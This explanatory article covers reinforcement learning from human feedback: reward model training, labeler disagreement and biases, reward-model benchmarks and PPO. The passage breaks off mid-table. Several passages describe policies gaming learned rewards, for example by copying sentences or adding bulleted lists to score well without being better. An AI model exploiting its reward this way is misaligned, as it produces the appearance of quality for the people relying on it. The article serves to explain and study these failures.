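# Training language models on human preferences: effects on instruction-following and calibration, and the use of trained models as graders

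## What training on human feedback is and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a machine-learning system on people's judgments of its output. For a language model, people typically compare several answers to the same request and mark the better ones. A separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Today it is one part of post-training, which is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text.

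Training on human feedback makes models much better at doing what a user asks. It can also damage their calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Both effects matter because developers and teachers have since started using these models to grade open-ended work by students and other models.

### What a base model does

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. (GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257.) Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

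P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Software generates text by drawing one token from the model's distribution, appending it and running the model again. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to give more probability to the tokens that come next in a vast body of mostly web text. A language model trained only this way is called a base model.

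This objective makes no reference to a user. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a 6-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The instruction looks like one line of a web page, where a likely next line is another topic of the same kind. After OpenAI trained the model on human feedback, it replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth. Similarly, Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model may continue "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet would.

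The base model often still has the knowledge. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then drifted to John McCain, an executive order on faith-based organizations and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original text prediction. That description suits light post-training, but Lambert thinks it fits less well now that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute behind leading models.

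An obvious remedy is to train the model to imitate good answers. This helps, and post-training still starts this way, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes weaknesses in imitation. The imitation objective doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless departures, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to give probability to every example in the data, including the poor ones. Training for quality therefore requires some measure of quality.

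### Policy, reward and the pipeline

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and scoring the results. Lambert explains it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. The rule it uses to choose an action based on the temperature is called the policy. The reward is a number, here 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy starts out random, and the learning algorithm gradually changes it to collect more reward.

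With language models, the prompt replaces the temperature and a complete answer replaces the switch. The policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It usually gets one reward for the whole answer, and then the episode ends. The thermostat's rule is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for a good explanation of the Moon landing, so RLHF uses a reward learned from people.

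Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the pipeline its standard form. They trained GPT-3 into a family of models named InstructGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors as labelers:

1. Labelers wrote demonstrations, that is, answers of the kind they wanted, and the base model trained to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The set had about 13,000 prompts.
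2. The models produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and labelers ranked them from best to worst.
3. A reward model, itself a language model altered to output a single number, trained on the rankings until it scored the preferred answers higher.
4. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of the high-scoring ones, while a penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

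Human judgment therefore affects the final model indirectly. People judge a limited sample of answers, and the reward model scores all the others in their place.

### From simulated robots to general instructions

The method was originally developed to reduce the amount of human feedback needed for training. Earlier systems had people score an agent's actions directly, which worked for simple tasks, but the deep reinforcement learning of the 2010s needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices while the agent trained to maximize it. The agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. People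 gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, at three to five seconds per comparison, and between 15 minutes and five hours of their time was enough for most tasks. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward function by hand. The researchers intended the method for tasks like this, where a person can recognize success without being able to demonstrate it.

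Two years later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model wrote in the intended style, which was cheerful in one experiment and vividly descriptive in another, and people preferred its text to the untuned model's 86% of the time.

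Summarization went less well. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the models became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source but skipped the preamble. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but liked them no better than the article's first three sentences. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some labelers seem to have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The training worked as designed, but the judgments it used relied partly on this shortcut. On one set of summaries, the labelers' choices matched the researchers' only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

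Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at OpenAI, tried to improve the quality of those judgments. They trained labelers with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of summary pairs, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The team used 64,832 comparisons of Reddit post summaries to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. With length held constant, people still preferred the summaries of a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model to the human ones about 65% of the time.

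InstructGPT extended this work from single tasks to a wide range of them. Its prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models, who asked for stories, brainstorming, rewriting, factual answers and much else. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of "human values". In January 2022 OpenAI made these models the default for its paying developers. It later trained ChatGPT with the same method but collected the data slightly differently.

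### RLHF in the post-training of 2025 and 2026

For a time, "RLHF" and "post-training" meant nearly the same thing. Lambert now divides post-training into SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the answer, for instance by running code or comparing a number, and supplies the reward. For preference training, many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model.

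In *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an open base model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction-following, then three stages on tool use, and finally RLHF. They put RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest to game. The longer a policy trains against one, the more chance it has to find answers that score well without being good.

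Human judgment also enters this process less directly than it did in 2022. Chang and colleagues collected no new labels. They used a public reward model and took 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset, ignoring the human choices that came with them. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, while the other scores they monitored during the run moved by at most 1.3 points. These gains are in the area RLHF is meant to improve, although the original vendor's own post-trained version still did better at creative writing, at 60.3%. When they used a more varied set of prompts, which the reward model could not score reliably, scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse.

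Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and found gains at each stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes models trained without RLHF. Every prompt in their reinforcement learning data had an answer that a program could check, and the report cites the noise of reward models as a reason to avoid them.

NVIDIA's reports show how quickly training pipelines change. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), published in April, RLHF was the last of three reinforcement learning phases. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from June, describes a pipeline that trains several specialist "teacher" models and distills their skills into a single student. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from October, includes an "alignment teacher" for chat, trained mainly by RLHF. The companies with the strongest models publish far less about their training methods, so these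 reports are an imperfect guide to what those companies do.

### Following instructions, knowing when you are right, and grading

Instruction-following is the ability to do what a user asks, including meeting explicit constraints such as a word limit or a format. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model puts 70% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them should be correct. A model can follow instructions well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

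Training a model to predict text favors calibration, at least for the next token, because the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose one token follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is very high in the 30% of cases where the second token follows.

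A preference reward has no term for calibration. If the reward model scores one answer above another, the policy earns more reward by shifting probability to the higher-scoring answer, even after that probability exceeds the answer's odds of being right. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this shift. The shift is welcome for instruction-following, since a user wants the model to obey a word limit nearly every time. When a factual question has an uncertain answer, it can raise the model's probability for an answer from a reasonable 70% to an unwarranted 99%.

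*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports measurements that fit this account. It compared successive training stages in openly documented Mistral and Llama model lines. Both DPO and RLVR increased confident errors, by a factor of up to 13.7 in one category, and the probabilities for the first token of the answer became more concentrated with each stage. The problem is therefore not limited to training on human preferences, which RLVR does not use. However, a count of confident errors is only indirect evidence about calibration, because a model that becomes more confident overall will also give more confident correct answers.

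Reading answers is slow and expensive, and a model trained to satisfy human judges looks like a natural substitute for them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 compared the answers to produce the Arena-Hard win rates above, with no person involved. Graders also supply rewards for training. Chang and colleagues used a language model with a rubric, a written list of criteria, to score answers in their instruction-following stage, and NVIDIA's alignment teacher trained on the average of scores for separate rubric items. A classroom teacher with a stack of student essays has much the same reason to try a model grader. But the grader may have learned its labelers' shortcuts along with their standards, and if its calibration is poor, the teacher can't use its confidence in a grade to decide which essays to reread.

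## Collecting human rankings and training the reward model

### Labelers, prompts and instructions

OpenAI recruited InstructGPT's labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Ouyang and colleagues screened the applicants because some prompts would touch on sensitive subjects. They measured how often each applicant agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of 7, and listed the cultural groups and topics for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The roughly 40 people selected were therefore chosen partly because their judgments matched the researchers' own.

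Labelers also wrote the first prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. They made up some of these prompts and based others on uses that people had described when they applied for access. Customers then sent real instructions to an early model trained on this material, using OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. The team took at most 200 prompts from any one user, filtered personal details out of the training prompts, and put all of each user's prompts in either the training data or the test data.

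| Dataset | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Most of these tasks had no single right answer. About 57% of the customer prompts in the ranking data asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while question answering and classification together made up about 18%.

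A labeler first read each answer separately, scored it from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the user's instruction or gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. Labelers were told to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. A helpful answer did what the user meant, even if the user had asked badly, and did not ramble. A truthful answer contained no false or misleading information, and a harmless one did not hurt people, property or the environment.

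When these qualities conflicted, labelers put helpfulness first in the training data but usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In the evaluations, a much more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not high-stakes, such as medicine or law. Ouyang and colleagues cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but putting them first in training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work. The reward model therefore learned from judgments that could rank a helpful answer above a more truthful one.

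### From a ranking to a score

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking uses a labeler's time efficiently because one careful reading of a prompt produces many comparisons. The team discarded ties.

OpenAI made the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which normally turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. It used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable and required far more compute.

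To train it, the researchers needed a formula connecting these numbers to the labelers' choices. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments that compare things in pairs. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. As in text prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, here the labeler's choice. For a prompt with K ranked answers, the training averages this over all the pairs:

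loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a reward of 1.2 and another 0.2. The model's probability that a labeler prefers the first answer depends on the difference, which is 1, and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731. If the labeler does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeler picks the other answer, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in rewards has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the labeler's choice, which is 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second. A label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore has a larger effect on training than one that agrees with it, even when the label is a mistake.

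The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same probability that a labeler prefers the first answer, 0.731, as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. Because the scale has no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues added a constant that made the labelers' own demonstrations average 0. This single constant doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. Labelers only compared answers to the same prompt, so raising every score for one prompt by 5 would leave the loss unchanged. A poem that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer to a tax question that scores 1.

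Nine answers to a prompt form 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, training updated the model on the same answer up to eight times, and the model overfitted, memorizing its training examples and doing worse on new ones. The team fixed this by treating all the pairs from a prompt as one batch element, so they contributed to a single update. This also saved computation because the network had to process each answer only once. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs.

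For the same reason, OpenAI trained on the ranking data only once. A single pass was standard practice for years, but it is not a firm rule. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting points and on several datasets, and eight of the 18 best were trained on their data twice.

### How often people agree

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A second group, which produced no training data and had not gone through the screening, agreed on 77.3%. These figures are typical. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), annotators hired to compare summaries agreed on 70.0%, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a figure of 63% for Anthropic's annotators.

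To test how well reward models learn these preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% of the training groups' choices. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned preferences the labelers shared. However, all five groups had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, so the test doesn't measure how well the models would predict other people's choices.

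No model can match every labeler when labelers contradict one another, so the highest possible accuracy is below 100%. The labelers' agreement rate puts bounds on that maximum. If every pair divided the labelers in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16, and a model that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen labeler 84% of the time. If instead some pairs were unanimous and the others were coin flips, the same model would match only 72.6% of the time. With an accuracy of 72%, InstructGPT's reward model may have been close to the maximum or more than ten points below it, depending on how the disagreements were distributed across pairs.

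Rewards also reflect how much labelers disagree. If 73% of them prefer one answer, the loss is lowest when its reward is about 1 higher than the other's. This difference is weak evidence of how much better the answer is, because a small improvement that most people notice can produce the same difference as a large one that a quarter of people dislike. Random mistakes shrink the differences but, with enough data, don't change the order. Mistakes that labelers share do change it. If most labelers overrate long answers, the reward model only learns that bias more precisely from more labels.

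To save money, OpenAI collected only one person's label for most comparisons, so it could not tell mistakes from differences in taste. Of the nineteen labelers who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. OpenAI's researchers also influenced the labels by writing the instructions and settling hard cases in a chat room. The customers who submitted the prompts came mostly from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees.

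A developer who chooses a human preference dataset is also choosing whose preferences to train on and the setting in which they were collected. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva and colleagues looked for the features that predicted people's choices in seven datasets. They used sparse autoencoders, neural networks that break a text's internal representation into a few readable features. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators in two other datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, disliked them. Visitors to LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models, tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. After the researchers reversed the labels on the harmful LMArena examples, safety scores rose by 37% with no loss in general performance.

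### Disagreement, facts and style

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information and doesn't include the rater's reasons, so Scheurer and colleagues also collected written criticism. Combining many such choices into one score loses more information.

In principle, the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement among labelers. If half of them prefer each answer, the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained reward models behave this way, using two datasets with several judgments per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

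They then read a sample of these cases to find the causes, and a case could have more than one. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. In one pair, for example, the two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Vague prompts contributed to about a fifth of the cases. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so most of the disagreement was a matter of taste or interpretation.

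The reward models did not reflect disagreement among annotators. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the majority votes in MultiPref gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed. The average was still 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, and on contested pairs the model favored one answer about as strongly as on agreed ones. Training on every individual vote lowered the probabilities but did not solve the problem. A policy trained on such rewards learns to favor one side's preference as strongly as if everyone had agreed. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer were considerably better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

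This complicates any estimate of how many labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are noisy in HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same series, and 47.8% in SHP, a collection of 355,456 comparisons based on Reddit votes. If the second figure is right, SHP's labels are little better than coin flips. The noise tends to be highest on ambiguous prompts, where Zhang's results suggest that people would honestly disagree, so part of it is probably differences in taste. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked existing labels with an independent reward model and found frequent conflicts, both with GPT-4's ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset and with averaged human scores in HelpSteer. Such a conflict is a reason to recheck the label, but the reward model may be wrong instead.

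Labelers can also get facts wrong, even when they are sincere and careful. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked. Zhang and colleagues note that labelers can still overlook errors or disagree about how much an error matters. When a labeler misses a false statement in a fluent answer, the reward model learns to score similar answers highly.

Instructions to labelers can also introduce errors. OpenAI told its labelers to reward honest admissions of uncertainty, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that labelers had rewarded hedging in general and that the reward model had learned to do the same. Many later reward models instead give higher scores to confident wording.

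Length and layout are much easier to see than accuracy. Scheurer and colleagues had a language model rewrite each summary five times in response to human criticism, then compared ways of choosing the best rewrite. In human evaluations, the longest rewrite beat a randomly chosen one 65% of the time, while the rewrite that a language model judged to have best used the criticism did so only 56% of the time. Longer rewrites may have been better on average, but a reward model trained on such judgments can do well by measuring length. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a family of open reward models, reports a related effect with layout. When the training data mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, the reward model tended to rely on superficial cues such as text format.

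Developers partly correct for this by hand. When Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air against a Skywork reward model, they subtracted a penalty that grew with the answer's length. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends length-controlled evaluations and regular audits to catch annotators whose standards drift. A length penalty addresses only a bias that someone has already noticed, and it also penalizes answers that need to be long.

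### Preference labels from language models

Many developers now get some or all of their comparisons from language models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) traces the practice to a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, whose reward model learned from human judgments of helpfulness and model-written judgments of harmlessness. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how developers can train on the probability that the labeling model gives to each option, rather than only on its choice, so that the training target reflects how close the comparison was. This works only if the labeling model is well calibrated.

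According to the same textbook, model feedback is more consistent than human feedback and better suited to tasks with clear criteria, while human feedback is better for subtle or subjective tasks. Consistency has a drawback, though, because a single labeling model repeats its biases in every comparison, whereas the individual biases of forty human labelers partly cancel out.

Combining human and language-model labeling seems to work best. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared several ways of curating preference labels. On both measures it reports, a language model working alone did worst, people working without one did better, and people working with one did better still. The best results came from a version that also retrieved relevant examples for the labeling model. The paper also found that a written description of what a good answer to each prompt required improved the model's labels, much as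 detailed instructions had helped OpenAI's labelers.

Another option is to collect human labels only where they help most. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a method by Miranda and colleagues that predicts how good a reward model would be after training on different mixtures of human and model labels, then uses those predictions to assign each comparison to a person or a model. They tested it on reward models and on choosing the best of several finished answers, but not on training a policy. The paper also raises a fairness concern, because if people label only a few of the comparisons, the choice of which ones determines whose preferences the data represents accurately.

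### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers choosing an off-the-shelf reward model usually compare the options by their accuracy on pairs of answers for which the better one is known. The first widely used test, RewardBench, appeared in 2024 and covered chat, safety and reasoning. It soon stopped being informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on the test as close to saturation.

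Newer tests of reward models target particular weaknesses. *RM-Bench* (2024) checks whether a reward model can separate substance from style. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the benchmark uses inserted errors and gives weaker answers a more polished look, so a reward model that judges by appearance scores badly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists other tests, including one for document-length answers and one that measures whether a reward model can follow an individual user's criteria.

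RewardBench 2 is the most thorough general test in this group. Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The best, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% at recognizing which answer obeyed a precise instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". Most of the other leading models scored below 55% on these precise instructions. A short program can check this kind of constraint perfectly, which is a good reason not to use a learned reward for it.

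One part of the test covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct color above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong colors should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones. Otherwise the policy would get a higher reward for always answering "red", although "green" is just as good.

Whether a high benchmark score predicts a better policy depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, using 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 score and performance on other tasks. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. In that setting, the benchmark identified the worst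 reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different model line from the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains why some reward model errors are harmless or even helpful, although ordinary accuracy counts them all equally. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average and lowers the probability of the rest. If a reward model puts two bad answers in the wrong order but scores both below the average, the policy still becomes less likely to give either, so the mistake does no harm. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can also help, because a policy that often produces mediocre answers may otherwise settle on them and take very long to find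 better ones.

The researchers trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models. The reward models' accuracy correlated only weakly with how much the policy improved, and in some settings the correlation was negative. A version of accuracy that ignored the harmless errors usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. RewardBench 2 scores predicted improvement less well than accuracy on examples from the prompts used in training, which suggests that developers should test a reward model on their own data. For practical reasons, the researchers used another reward model to measure "true" quality, but the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the answers.

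A reward model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. This is visible in generative reward models, which write out an assessment before they choose. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. One reply is kind and the other clinical, and the reward model correctly picks the kind one, but explains that its bulleted list is easier to scan. To measure how often this happens, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare such explanations with reference explanations that it had written itself. They looked closely at two reward models with nearly equal accuracy:

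| Test set | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Right verdicts with wrong reasons: Qwen3-14B | Right verdicts with wrong reasons: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two different reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. A reward model that rewards bulleted lists can do well on a benchmark where better answers happen to have them, but a policy can then earn reward by adding lists to any answer. Training reward models to give sound reasons as well as correct verdicts reduced the problem and led to better policies.

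A reward model that reasons before judging can be more accurate yet train a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reward models that reason before judging two stories with models that answer immediately. The reasoning models were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the others trained the better story-writing policy in seven of eight matched settings. With 4-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained by the reasoning model peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the other policy peaked at 961. The two kinds of reward model were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The ratings came from a larger model trained on Reddit votes, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

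## Optimizing the language model against the reward

### One training step of PPO

A reward model scores finished answers but doesn't supply better ones, so the policy has to find them by trial and error. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this, an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. With a language model, one training step works like this:

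1. The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The reward model gives the answer a score.
3. The algorithm subtracts a KL penalty, which is larger the more likely the policy has become to write this answer, compared with the SFT model.
4. Another network, the value function, predicts how much reward the policy should expect. The actual reward minus this prediction is called the advantage.
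5. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one, within a limit.

Suppose an answer scores 1.5, and the policy is now 7.4 times as likely to write it as the SFT model was. The KL penalty is β log 7.4, or about 2β, where the developer chooses the coefficient β. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, which leaves a reward of 1.3. If the value function predicted 0.9, the advantage is 0.4 and the answer becomes more likely. If it predicted 1.6, the advantage is −0.3 and the answer becomes less likely. Subtracting the prediction is useful because some prompts get high scores whatever the policy writes. In practice, the algorithm does this calculation token by token. Ouyang and colleagues applied the KL penalty at every token and started the value function from a copy of the reward model.

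Writing answers is slow, so PPO uses each batch of them for several updates. After the first update, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers, and more updates on the same batch can change it drastically. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

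where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability reaches 0.12. With a negative advantage, there is nothing to gain from pushing it below 0.08. Taking the minimum means that if an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the objective still pushes it back. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

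Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, but small moves add up over a long run. The KL penalty limits the total distance from the SFT model.

### InstructGPT's objective

The full objective for InstructGPT was to maximize

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

where E stands for an average and π(y|x) is the policy's probability for answer y to prompt x. The first average is over customer prompts and the policy's own answers to them. The second is over passages z from the text on which OpenAI had originally trained GPT-3.

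The log ratio in the first part, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the SFT model. It is zero when the two give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Without this term, the policy could learn to give answers unlike any that labelers had compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. It could also learn to give the same high-scoring answer every time it sees a prompt, since nothing else in the reward favors variety.

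The last term, weighted by γ, keeps the policy good at predicting ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because plain PPO made the model worse at several standard language tests, and they called the result PPO-ptx. Raising β instead greatly reduced the reward, and scores on the two reading tests they checked never fully recovered. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to answers to customer prompts, while the pretraining term covers other kinds of text directly.

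For the largest model, this stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about twelve times as much as supervised fine-tuning.

### The policy that maximizes the penalized reward

PPO approaches its target gradually, but the target itself has an exact formula. For a single prompt, and leaving out the pretraining term, the problem is to choose probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

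where π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total, so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β )

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective turns it into

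β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy.

Take a prompt with three possible answers:

| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
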